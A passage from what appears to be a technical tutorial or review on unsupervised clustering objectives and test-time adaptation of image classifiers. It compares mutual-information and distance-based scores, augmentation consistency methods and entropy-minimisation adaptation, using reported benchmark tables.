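| Correct label, with certainty | 2 and 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct label, 90% sure each time | 2.6 and 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Label by odd or even file number, with certainty | 4 and 6 | 1 | 1 |

The odd/even labelling no longer ties with the correct one and now scores below the correct classifier that is only 90% sure. This works because snout length happens to separate cats from dogs. If the measurement had been background brightness, the MMD score would have favoured a split by background.

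Ohl and colleagues also compare clusters with each other instead of with the whole dataset. If three equal clouds are centred at −2, 0 and 2, the average of the middle cloud equals the overall average, so a linear MMD score that compares each cluster with the whole dataset is no higher when the middle cloud has its own cluster. Three correct clusters score 1.33, and so do two clusters that each take half of the middle cloud. Comparing the clusters in pairs gives 1.78 for the three clusters and 1.33 for the two.

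In the demonstration with a free table of memberships, mutual information missed the three clouds and the distance-based MMD score recovered them. The table had 300 adjustable numbers, three for each of 100 points. Ohl and colleagues describe it as a simplistic stand-in for the most flexible deep network, but it is an extreme one because a real network takes the data points as input and the table does not.

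### Digits and photographs

The tests on real images used MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs. The plain network in the table has one hidden layer, LeNet-5 is a small network designed for images, and ResNet-18 is a much deeper one. The figures are adjusted Rand indices for models with ten available clusters. All distance-based rows compare each cluster with the whole dataset.

| Score used in training | MNIST, plain network | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR10, LeNet-5 | CIFAR10, ResNet-18 |
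|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.320 | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Wasserstein on raw pixels | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| MMD on SimCLR features | not tested | not tested | 0.157 | 0.122 |

On MNIST, ordinary k-means scores 0.367, and a plain network trained on mutual information scored lower. LeNet-5 suits images better than the plain network, but switching to it cut the score by more than half. Ohl and colleagues attribute the drop to the different notion of neighbourhood that LeNet-5's design implies. The distance-based scores hardly changed, as one would expect if the network's design alone determines which images are grouped together under mutual information.

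On MNIST, total variation with clusters compared in pairs scored 0.422 with the plain network, beating k-means and MMD even though it is computed only from outputs. Ohl and colleagues suggest that its bounded gradients lead to steadier training. Its score fell to 0.161 with LeNet-5, so its success also seems to have depended on the network.

On CIFAR10, distances between raw pixels barely help, because two photographs of cats can differ in nearly every pixel. K-means on the pixels scores only 0.041. The larger gains came from features computed by SimCLR, a network that other researchers had trained without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. LeNet-5 reached 0.157 with these features. ResNet-18 reached at most 0.145, with the version of MMD that compares clusters in pairs.

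But k-means applied directly to the SimCLR features scores 0.147. Moving from pixels to SimCLR features raised the k-means score by 0.106, and replacing k-means with the best network trained on a GEMINI score added another 0.010, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features. The GEMINI networks used no altered copies of images in their own training, but SimCLR had learned its features from such copies.

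ResNet-18 with mutual information scores 0.008, close to what a grouping unrelated to the ten classes would get. Ohl and colleagues believe that this network can draw any boundary and so behaves like the free table. They may be right, but the score cannot confirm it, because the index measures only agreement with the ten classes. A grouping by overall colour could score about as low as a hash labelling.

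### Where plain mutual information did well

Ohl and colleagues found a small advantage for plain mutual information in one test. They drew points from four distributions in the plane, three of them bell-shaped and the fourth with such heavy tails that some of its points landed extremely far away. Because of these outliers, k-means scored 0. A small network trained 20 times on mutual information averaged 0.939, while the four distance-based versions averaged between 0.915 and 0.922. A classifier that knew the true distributions scored 0.989.

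So mutual information can work very well with a small network and well-separated clusters, but the result is fragile. With a milder fourth distribution, its average score fell to 0.883, with wide variation between runs, while k-means reached 0.965 and the two distance-based versions that compare clusters in pairs reached 0.968 and 0.970. When the network had eight clusters available instead of four, mutual information dropped from 0.939 to 0.742 on the original data, while the MMD version that compares each cluster with the whole dataset scored 0.908. An obvious explanation is that the balance term penalises a model for leaving the extra clusters empty.

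Distance-based scores can fail in a worse way. Ohl and colleagues trained a small network on two moons, a standard test dataset of two facing crescents of points. Mutual information did not separate the crescents, and the Wasserstein score did so only with a specially constructed distance. The researchers linked the closest pairs of points (typically the closest 5%) and measured the distance between any two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. Points at opposite ends of one crescent are then connected through their neighbours, while a point on the other crescent may be many links away, or unreachable, even if it is close in a straight line.

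They report that with Euclidean distance, the Wasserstein score would have led to much the same wrong boundary as mutual information, because the wrong split has a larger Wasserstein distance than the correct one. When the true classes are equal in size, a wrong balanced labelling can at best tie with the correct one under S. Under the Wasserstein score, a poorly chosen distance can make the wrong labelling the single highest-scoring one.

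### Should the model or the objective supply the geometry?

Bridle and colleagues hoped that S would be useful if the model was simple enough, while the GEMINI experiments suggest that the objective itself should include information about distances. The tutorial by Ohl and colleagues includes a test relevant to both ideas, which uses points arranged in two concentric circles.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
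|---|---|
| RIM with a straight boundary | −0.003 |
| Network with 20 hidden units, mutual information | 0.278 |
| The same network, distance-based score with a kernel | 1.000 |
| RIM with a kernel and no penalty | 1.000 |

The model in the first row is too simple, since no straight line can separate a circle from another inside it. The model in the last row maximised plain mutual information, with λ set to zero, and still found the circles perfectly. Its kernel measures similarity by a smooth function of distance, which supplied the geometric information missing from the objective.

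However, the model in the last row has a weight for every training point and label, and with this kernel it can represent any labelling of the training points. It could therefore have produced scrambled versions of the circles that scored just as high. Training presumably found the circles because smooth functions are the easiest for this model to reach. The network with 20 hidden units had far fewer parameters, yet it failed. Success seems to depend on whether the labellings a model reaches most easily match the clusters in the data, and its parameter count is a poor guide to that. This evidence comes from one toy dataset with fixed random seeds.

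An objective that includes distances depends less on such luck. It worked for the free table, which has no preference for smooth labellings, and its results on MNIST were similar for both networks. But it needs a suitable distance, and for photographs the researchers had to take one from a network that someone else had trained. Comparing inputs is also computationally demanding. The memory needed for the MMD scores grows with the square of the training batch size, and the 2022 paper advises against the pairwise Wasserstein version for more than about ten clusters.

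The evidence so far suggests that whether the geometry suits the data matters more than whether it is in the model or the objective. The kernel solved the circles problem in either position, and on CIFAR10, changing the features had about ten times the effect of changing the objective.

The tutorial similarly concludes that deep clustering with mutual information probably owes its recent successes more to clever regularisation than to the objective. In 2017, researchers replaced weight penalties with a requirement that labels stay the same under tiny changes to the input, and they later turned to altered copies, such as cropped or rotated images. The tutorial also points out that most benchmarks consist of images with a known number of classes, so researchers know how many clusters to look for. Years of work on images have shown them which alterations preserve the content. These benchmarks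 rarely include tables of measurements, such as medical records.

Without true classes, it is also hard to tell whether a chosen kernel or penalty suits the data. One common check is the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. According to the tutorial, the score can mislead if it uses a different distance from the one used for clustering. For the two circles, straight-line distance would lower the correct clustering's score, since points on opposite sides of the outer circle are farther from each other than from the inner circle.

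Ohl and colleagues acknowledge that they "rigged" the circles example, choosing models, distances and alterations because they knew which clusters they wanted. They write that in real exploratory work, experts on the data would have to supply those assumptions.

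## Requiring the same label for altered copies of an input

An expert who cannot supply a good distance between photographs may still know which changes to a photograph do not matter. For example, cropping a picture of a cat, mirroring it or shifting its colours still leaves a picture of a cat. Researchers can build this knowledge into clustering by requiring a model to give the same label to an input and its *altered copies*, or augmentations, which are changed versions of the input that should keep its label.

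This requirement rules out a literal hash of the file, which would label a copy without regard to the original's label. But a model could still meet the requirement by identifying the photograph a copy came from and returning an arbitrary label for that photograph. Whether the requirement excludes this solution depends on whether different photographs can produce the same altered copy.

### Small worst-case changes

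Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, combined the balance-plus-confidence score S with a penalty on inconsistent labels. Their method is known as IMSAT. For an input x and an altered copy x̃, the penalty is

R(x, x̃) = −[p(1 | x) log₂ p(1 | x̃) + … + p(K | x) log₂ p(K | x̃)]

Suppose the model is certain that x shows a cat. The penalty is 0 if it is equally certain about the copy, 0.15 if it is 90% sure, and 3.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of only 10%. Training minimises the average of R minus λS, where λ now sets the weight of S. In the experiments, a limit on how far the average output could stray from equal shares replaced the balance term.

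For each input, the main version of IMSAT searches all changes up to a certain size for the one that increases R the most, so it needs no list of harmless changes. One extra forward and backward pass through the network approximates this change well. If a boundary between labels runs close to an input, some small change will carry the input across it, and the penalty will be large. Training therefore pushes the boundaries into regions with few inputs. The penalty requires a margin between the inputs themselves, not only between the features that the network computes from them.

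Hu and colleagues compared IMSAT with the same network trained on S plus a penalty on large weights, as in RIM. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 runs, with the clusters labelled in the way that maximises accuracy.

| Dataset | S with weight penalty | IMSAT, random small changes | IMSAT, worst-case small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 58.5 | 89.6 | 98.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26.8 | 35.9 | 57.3 |
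| Omniglot (characters) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR100 (photographs) | 13.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 40.3 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| STL (photographs) | 92.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Reuters (news stories) | 62.3 | 71.9 | 71.0 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 25.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

Worst-case changes beat the weight penalty on all eight datasets, by margins ranging from less than 2 points on STL to 40 on MNIST. For the three photograph datasets, the inputs were features from a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and STL consists of ImageNet pictures. Those features probably separated the STL classes before clustering. On 20news, a linear classifier with a weight penalty reached 50.9%, well above every deep network. The researchers used one group of settings for all the datasets, but they chose it by comparing accuracies, so the true classes had some influence on that choice.

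### Comparing the labels of two copies

*Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques, 2018) makes this requirement part of the score. Its method, IIC, maximises the mutual information between the label of an image and the label of its altered copy.

To compute it, one builds a table with K rows and K columns. For each pair, the entry in row c and column c′ increases by the probability of label c for the image times the probability of label c′ for the copy. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a joint distribution P, and the score is

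I(z; z′) = sum over c and c′ of P(c, c′) log₂ [ P(c, c′) / (P(c) P(c′)) ]

The maximum is log₂ K, as for S. A model reaches it by giving each image and its copy the same label with certainty and using all labels equally often. For the six photographs of cats and dogs, with many altered copies of each, the two scores compare as follows.

| How the model labels photographs and copies | S | IIC score |
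|---|---|---|
| Correct label, with certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Correct label, 90% sure each time | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Balanced hash of the exact pixels | 1 | about 0 |
| A new coin toss for every picture | about 1 | about 0 |
| Odd or even number of the original file | 1 | 1 |

The hash of the pixels and the coin toss score zero under IIC, because a photograph's label does not predict its copy's label. The odd/even labelling still scores as high as the correct one if the model can identify the file each copy came from.

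Ji and colleagues started from random weights and reached accuracies of 99.2% on MNIST, 61.7% on CIFAR10, 59.6% on STL10 and 25.7% on CIFAR100 with its classes merged into 20. The CIFAR10 result comes from the best of five output layers, selected by the loss. The average across the five was 57.6%.

Their main ablations, all on STL10, do not show how much of this comes from the altered copies, because every version keeps them. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 47.0% when each image appeared once in a training batch instead of five times with different alterations, which suggests that comparing several copies helps. But removing an auxiliary output layer that sorts the images into a larger number of clusters, a change unrelated to the alterations, lowered accuracy even more, from 59.6% to 43.8%.

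### Labels for numbered images

*Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) starts from random labels and alternates between two steps. The first trains a network to predict the current labels from altered copies of the images. The second reassigns the labels to match the network's predictions as well as possible while giving each label the same number of images.

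Both steps reduce the same loss, and the researchers show that minimising it amounts to maximising the mutual information between an image's label and its *index*, its number in the dataset. Neither this objective nor S can explain why the method ends up with one equal division of the images rather than another.

One of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of reassigning labels during training. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet with 3,000 labels, then tested the features of its fourth layer by fitting a linear classifier to the true classes. The classifier was right 44.7% of the time when labels had been reassigned 80 times, and 18.3% of the time when every image had kept its random starting label. The random labels were equally common and all copies of an image shared one, so a network that fitted them perfectly would have reached the lowest possible loss.

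The useful labelling must therefore come from the reassignments. Each one moves images towards labels to which the network already assigns high probability. Since networks tend to learn widely shared patterns first, the labels gradually follow those patterns. Asano and colleagues also describe the alterations as crucial, because altering the images limits which patterns can persist.

They accept that the same images can be clustered in many equally good ways, for example by colour, size or viewpoint, and use this by training one network on ten labellings at once. Doing so raised accuracy from 44.7% to 46.7% for AlexNet and from 51.8% to 61.5% for ResNet-50. This works because their goal is to learn good features, which doesn't require any single labelling to be the right one.

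### Counting the labellings that remain

Two inputs belong to the same group if some altered copy could have come from either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For example, if A shares a copy with B and B shares one with C, all three are in the same group. A model that assigns labels with certainty and never changes an input's label between copies must give the whole group one label. That label can still be arbitrary, and any hash of the groups that uses the labels equally often maximizes the objective.

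Suppose that, among the six photographs, files 1 and 2 share a copy, as do files 4 and 5. Requiring the same label for copies leaves four of the 20 balanced labellings. These are the correct grouping and the one that swaps files 3 and 6, each of which can have its two labels assigned in two ways.

For G groups of equal size, where K divides G, the earlier count of maximisers applies with groups in place of inputs:

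G! / ((G/K)!)^K

If 1,000 inputs form 50 groups of 20 and all inputs in a group must get the same label, about 5 × 10^43 labellings with 10 labels still reach the maximum, compared with 8 × 10^987 without the requirement. If each true class consists of five whole groups, only 3,628,800 of the 5 × 10^43 labellings match the classes. Because groups stay together, a labelling drawn at random from those that reach the maximum has an average adjusted Rand index of 0.18 instead of 0.

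If the groups coincide with the ten classes, only the 10! renamings of the correct labelling remain, which is the best possible outcome without labels. If no two inputs share a copy, every input is its own group and all 8 × 10^987 labellings remain. Exchanging the labels of two inputs and all their copies then leaves the score unchanged. The requirement is a linking term, since re-pairing individual copies changes its value, but it connects different inputs only through the copies they share.

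### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues developed a theory around such groups in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021). Their *augmentation graph* has a point for every altered copy of every possible input, and a line between any two copies that could come from the same original. Pictures of two very different French bulldogs may be connected by a long chain of bulldog pictures, each similar to the next, even if most of the chain is missing from the training set.

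The theory concerns *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give each input a list of k numbers, f(x), rather than a label. The lists should be similar for copies of the same input and dissimilar for copies of different ones. HaoChen and colleagues use the loss

L(f) = −2 × average of f(x) · f(x⁺) + average of (f(x) · f(x⁻))²

where x and x⁺ are copies of the same input, and x and x⁻ are copies drawn independently. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent, up to a linear transformation, to spectral clustering of the graph, a classic way to find parts with few connections between them.

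The main theorem assumes that the graph has few lines between true classes and at most m well-separated parts. If k is larger than m, a linear classifier on the features can recover the true classes with small error. The number of labelled examples it needs grows in proportion to k.

The theorem allows each true class to be any merger of the separate parts. With 50 parts, somewhat more than 50 features are enough to keep them apart, and labelled examples later determine which parts belong together. A clustering method with ten labels has to merge the parts during training, when every balanced merger gets the same score.

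### When inputs share no copies

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) object in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that real alterations may leave the graph in far too many pieces. If no two inputs share a copy, the graph has a separate piece for every input, and the theorem would need more features than there are inputs.

They also prove that no other argument from the loss alone can help in this situation. If there are two equally common classes and far fewer features than inputs, then for any network there is another function with the same or a lower contrastive loss whose features are almost useless for telling the classes apart. The proof again uses re-pairing, this time shuffling whole sets of copies so that each input and its copies take over the features of another input and its copies.

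To test whether real images are in this situation, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network for each CIFAR10 class to identify which of the 5,000 training images an altered copy came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies made with standard alterations, so copies of different images hardly overlap, at least among 5,000 images. This does not quite refute the augmentation graph, which includes all possible images. With many more images of each class, close neighbours would be more common and the originals harder to identify.

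IMSAT's worst-case changes may not overlap much either. They extend to a quarter of the distance between an input and its tenth-nearest neighbour, so two inputs share a changed version only if they are within about half the distance to that neighbour. Few MNIST digits are likely to have another digit that close. If so, a hash of the digits would also satisfy IMSAT's requirement, and IMSAT's 98.4% accuracy depends partly on which boundaries the network learns most easily.

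Saunshi and colleagues built an artificial example in which a low loss does not guarantee useful features. Each input is a list of numbers, all 1 or −1, and its class depends only on the first few. The alterations shrink the remaining numbers, which are irrelevant to the class, by a random factor. Shrinking a number preserves its sign, so the original input can always be recovered from an altered copy.

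| Model | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible loss, useful features | 4.939 | 100 |
| Best possible loss, useless features | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight penalty | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The first two models are hand-built and the others are trained. Among the trained models, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy. Some functions could lower the loss further by identifying individual inputs, but the linear model cannot compute them.

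They found the same pattern in photographs when they added a few pseudorandom "hash pixels" to each CIFAR10 image, which identified the original image behind every altered copy. A vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, two networks with few built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18 but classified the images little better than chance. ResNet-18, which combines neighbouring pixels at every layer, classified them about as well as it did without the hash pixels. All of these figures come from unseen images, so memorising the training set does not explain the failures.

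Nobody supplied labels here, so this result is stronger evidence than the random-label experiments provide that training can find a meaningless solution by itself, although the researchers did plant the pixels. Without planted pixels, all three networks performed similarly under the full set of standard alterations, but they differed more when the researchers removed random cropping and mirroring. In tests on news articles, a model that only counts words reached about 90% accuracy under four kinds of alteration, while a transformer lowered the loss without a matching gain in accuracy.

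In response, *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) included the network in its theory. It shows that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its design and ignores many others in the data. The number of features can then be much smaller than the number of separate groups. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) examined contrastive learning when the training pairs are not diverse enough to determine the solution. In its experiments, more data did not help, and the networks recovered the underlying structure only with suitable restrictions on their design.

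### Which classes the alterations favour

Hu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of alteration matters, using 100 kinds of handwritten character from Omniglot. IMSAT reached 24.0% with worst-case small changes, 45.1% with random stretching, shifting, rotation and shearing, and 70.0% with both. The random distortions suited this dataset unusually well, because the researchers had used the same procedure to add 20 distorted versions of each drawing. Perfectly consistent labels under these distortions would put all versions of a drawing in one group, but would not by themselves group different people's drawings of the same character.

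If the alterations are too weak, a model can still group inputs by unwanted patterns. Ji and colleagues filtered their photographs to emphasise edges, because clusters could otherwise form around trivial cues such as colour. Even so, IIC sometimes confused animals that looked alike, such as a cat and a deer with a similar coat pattern.

Alterations that are too strong can rule out the correct answer. Suppose heavy cropping can reduce both file 3, a cat, and file 4, a dog, to the same patch of grass. Eight of the 20 balanced labellings of the six photographs give these two files the same label, and all eight are wrong. The correct labelling loses points whenever that patch appears. The loss is small if such crops are rare, which is why the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues still holds with a few connections between classes.

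*Hard Regularization to Prevent Deep Online Clustering Collapse without Data Augmentation* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes a method that uses no altered copies, so it doesn't require knowing which changes preserve the class. The method assigns each input to a nearby cluster centre, with a penalty for clusters that already have many members. On four image datasets and one of human activities, it gave more accurate clusters than other methods that use no copies. As in self-labelling, balancing the clusters approximately maximises the mutual information between labels and input numbers, so the distances to the centres have to determine which inputs belong together. The network learns the features used to compute those distances during the same training, so the clusters depend on which features it learns.

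## Adapting a trained classifier to unlabelled data

Unlike a clustering network, which has to find its groups from scratch, a classifier trained on labelled images starts with useful features. But it may have to work on data unlike its training data, such as images taken in fog or by a hospital's new scanner. Its accuracy can then fall sharply, even though the labels still mean the same things. In *test-time adaptation*, the model keeps learning from new, unlabelled inputs while it is in use. *Source-free domain adaptation* is similar but makes several passes over a stored collection of unlabelled inputs. In both settings the original training data are unavailable, often because of privacy or size, so the only remaining information about the old labels is in the model's weights.

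When the new data has no labels, researchers often train the classifier on a score computed only from its outputs. These methods often work, even though labelling the new inputs with a hash function would score at least as well as labelling them correctly, as in clustering.

### Adjusting less than 1% of the weights

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the confidence term alone. For each batch of new images, their method lowers

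L = average H(output)

Tent has no balance term to exclude constant solutions and relies on restricting what training can change. Many networks contain *normalisation layers*, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. Tent recomputes them from the new images and adjusts only the scale γ and the shift β to lower L. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

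The table gives error rates in per cent. The corrupted images contain noise, blur, fog and similar defects at the highest severity. In the last row, a network trained on photographs of house numbers classifies handwritten digits.

| New data | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, corrupted | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR100, corrupted | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| MNIST digits | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

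On the corrupted images, most of the improvement came from the new means and standard deviations, which require no score. Lowering the entropy contributed 3.0 of the 26.5 points on CIFAR10, but 5.7 of the 8.2 points on the digits. Adapting on one set of images worked almost as well for other images of the same kind, so the network had not simply memorised a label for each image.

### Freezing the final layer

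Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, changed far more of the network and used the full balance-plus-confidence score S. They divide the classifier into an encoder g, which turns an image into features, and a final layer h, which turns features into label probabilities. Their method, SHOT, freezes h and trains g to minimise

L = average H(h(g(x))) − H(average h(g(x)))

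This is S with its sign reversed. The frozen layer fixes which region of the feature space counts as each class, such as "cat", and the encoder learns to place new images in these regions.

The full version of SHOT adds a term that links outputs to inputs. For each label, it averages the features of the new images, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that label. It then gives every image the label of the nearest average, repeats both steps once, and trains the encoder to predict the resulting labels. Pairing the outputs with different images would change these averages.

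The next table gives accuracy in per cent. Office and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and VisDA-C requires a model trained on computer-generated images to recognise real objects.

| Training on the new data | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Confidence term | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Confidence and balance terms | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
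| Full SHOT | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, the confidence term alone made the model worse. Adding the balance term raised accuracy on all three datasets, and the linking term then added 1.3 to 2.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a score computed only from the model's outputs.

### Why the labels usually keep their meaning

To see how this is possible, take two labels. Let p be the probability of "cat" for one photograph, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model favours "cat". A training step on the confidence term pushes z by an amount proportional to

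p(1 − p) × z

The prediction for each photograph therefore moves towards the label that already has the highest probability. If the predictions could change independently, every photograph would keep its initial label and accuracy would not change.

The gains must come from the weights shared across photographs. A change that makes the model more certain about the clearer cats also affects a doubtful cat with similar features, and may move it to the correct side. The push towards certainty is strongest when the model is about 82% sure and vanishes at 50%, so fairly confident predictions influence the weights more than doubtful ones do. This helps if the confident predictions are mostly right. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on corrupted images. But *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a network can also lower entropy by enlarging all its scores,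 which raises its confidence without changing any label.

With the balance term included, the push becomes proportional to

p(1 − p) × (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the value of z for the average probability p̄. The dividing line moves from 50% to p̄. Suppose fog makes the model lean towards "cat", so that it gives three cats a probability of 90% and three dogs 60%. The confidence term pushes all six photographs towards "cat". Since p̄ is 75%, S pushes the cats towards "cat" and the dogs towards "dog".

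In both cases, the model's starting outputs determine which way training moves each prediction. If the model had started out confident in scrambled labels, the same training would have made it more confident in them. The link between labels and content therefore comes from the starting weights and from whatever training cannot change.

Freezing the final layer only weakly ties outputs to inputs, because a flexible encoder can still send any image to any region of feature space, as in clustering. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. If an image of the second class has the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), training may push the output to certainty on the first class.

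If this explanation is right, adaptation should fail when the starting model is poor, when training runs long enough for the model to drift away from its starting point, or when too much of the network can change.

### Poor starting models

Tent failed when the network was already inaccurate on the new data. When Wang and colleagues reversed the digit test, training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8% after adaptation.

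*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied such failures on corrupted ImageNet photographs. With random noise at severity 3 out of 5, a ResNet-50 network adapted well under Tent. At severity 5, it began giving nearly all images the same label, a failure known as *collapse*. The gradients surged as the collapse began and then shrank almost to zero, so later updates could do little to reverse it.

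However, accuracy is a bad way to judge whether a starting point is poor. The next table gives accuracies in per cent at severity 5, with images arriving one at a time.

| Network and corruption | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fog | 33.6 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, frost | 47.3 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, pixelation | 28.4 | 49.2 |
| Vision transformer, Gaussian noise | 9.5 | 42.2 |
| Vision transformer, shot noise | 6.7 | 1.0 |

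One network's accuracy more than quadrupled from below 10%, while another's fell by more than half from almost 50%.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that the important factor is how unevenly the model uses its labels before adaptation. They give examples from ImageNet and from microscope images of breast tissue, where the model had trained on images from a different hospital. The figures are percentages of all images.

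| New data | Label | True share | Predicted, before | Predicted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

At hospital 5, the starting model called only 15% of the images "tumour", so it missed at least 70% of the tumours. Nielen and colleagues explain that the change of hospital had moved many tumour images across the frozen boundary, into the region for normal tissue. Lowering the entropy then moved them further into that region, until the model missed every tumour. These are a few selected cases, but they fit the formula for the push. Errors add up in the shared weights when they all favour one label, but can partly cancel out when they are scattered.

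Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a related result. They study vision-language models such as CLIP, which label an image by comparing its features with those of each label's name. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so that many images favour the same label. If every image in a batch ranks one label first, the average probability of that label is at least

2^(−average H)

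with H in bits. Once the average entropy is down to 0.1 bits, the label's share is at least 93%. In this situation, the better the training succeeds, the more complete the collapse. Kang and Guo tested seven models and observed collapse on nearly all of them.

The balance term helps little when all the outputs are alike, because z − z̄ is then close to zero for every image and S barely changes the outputs. Kang and Guo therefore add a term that pulls the average output towards a chosen set of label proportions. They prove that when all the outputs are identical, the best solution of their objective keeps every label in use, which rules out collapse. Their method was the most accurate in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. But the new term depends only on the average output, so it isn't a linking term, and the proof doesn't cover which images get which label.

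### Long runs

The evidence that long runs cause failure is mixed. On the handwritten digits, Tent's error fell from 10.0% after one pass to 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. Longer training can evidently help when the classifier starts out accurate and the data stay the same.

Niu and colleagues tested a longer and more varied stream, with 750,000 images and 15 corruptions mixed together. At severity 3, ResNet-50 fell from 54.0% to 33.1% under Tent, although it had handled random noise alone at that severity. A vision transformer rose from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3 but fell from 29.9% to 16.5% at severity 5. The researchers see this as a sign that long runs are unstable. The mixture of corruptions may also have contributed, since the test did not separate its effect from that of the stream's length.

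The paper's method, SAR, skips images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum. It also looks for weights at which the entropy stays low after small changes to them. On the same mixed stream at severity 5, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 38.3% and the transformer's to 57.1%. As a last resort, SAR resets the weights to their starting values if the running average of the entropy falls below a threshold. Training is meant to lower the entropy, but SAR treats entropy that is too low as a sign of collapse. In another test, these resets raised the transformer's accuracy on snowy images from 19.7% to 49.1%.

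According to Nielen and colleagues, *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) found that lowering entropy tightens groups of images with the same predicted label, and that adaptation can fail when these groups drift away from the original class centres. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, looks for earlier warnings in the features and reports that one measure, feature inequity, grows faster and faster before a collapse.

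Resets also have drawbacks. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that they can discard useful learning, and proposes a way to choose when to reset and which parts of the network to reset. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that on one long and severe benchmark, every method with resets did worse than an existing method without them. A reset restores the link to the old labels, but this helps little if the original model performs very poorly on the new data.

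### How much of the network can change

Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never beat the unadapted model. But on VisDA-C, updating everything except the final layer reduced the error to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary Tent and 56.1% without adaptation. SHOT also trains its entire encoder. The number of free weights therefore cannot fully explain why updating all of them failed.

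The final layer may deserve special caution, since Wang and colleagues also found that training it alone helped at first and then did harm. But *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from freezing it in three methods that normally train it along with the encoder. The average score of one method was unchanged, another's rose by 0.36 points and the third's fell by 3.65. The third method uses a linking term, which trains the model to give each image an output that agrees with those of its neighbours in feature space, so freezing the final layer may be less necessary there.

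### When the new classes are unequal

The balance term encodes an assumption about the new data, which *Unsupervised Multi-source Domain Adaptation Without Access to Source Data* (2021) states as a preference for labels assigned evenly across the dataset.

Suppose the six photographs show five cats and one dog. The model gives "cat" a probability of 90% for four of the cats, 70% for the fifth and 10% for the dog, so all six labels are correct. The average probability of "cat" is 73%, so S pushes the fifth cat towards "dog", although the confidence term alone would have pushed it towards "cat". The shift in the dividing line that corrected the labels of the three dogs in the fog introduces an error here.

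At hospital 5, the model labelled 85% of the images "normal" because the data had changed. A perfect model could produce the same collection of outputs at a clinic where 85% of the samples really are normal. Deciding whether to correct the imbalance therefore requires information beyond the outputs.

Kang and Guo face this choice when they set the target for the average output. Fixed proportions ignore the real mix of classes. The model's own average output includes the bias caused by corruption, and accuracy fell sharply when they used it as the target. As a compromise, they rank the labels for each image and give the top label a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. They average these weights over the first few batches, before any adaptation, and then shrink the differences between labels. This limits the influence of overconfident outputs but also shrinks real differences.

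Nielen and colleagues instead divide each image's entropy loss by how often the model predicts that image's label, so a common label has no more influence on training than a rare one. This is less strict than requiring the model to predict every label equally often, but it still gives extra weight to images whose predicted label is rare, even when the class really is rare.

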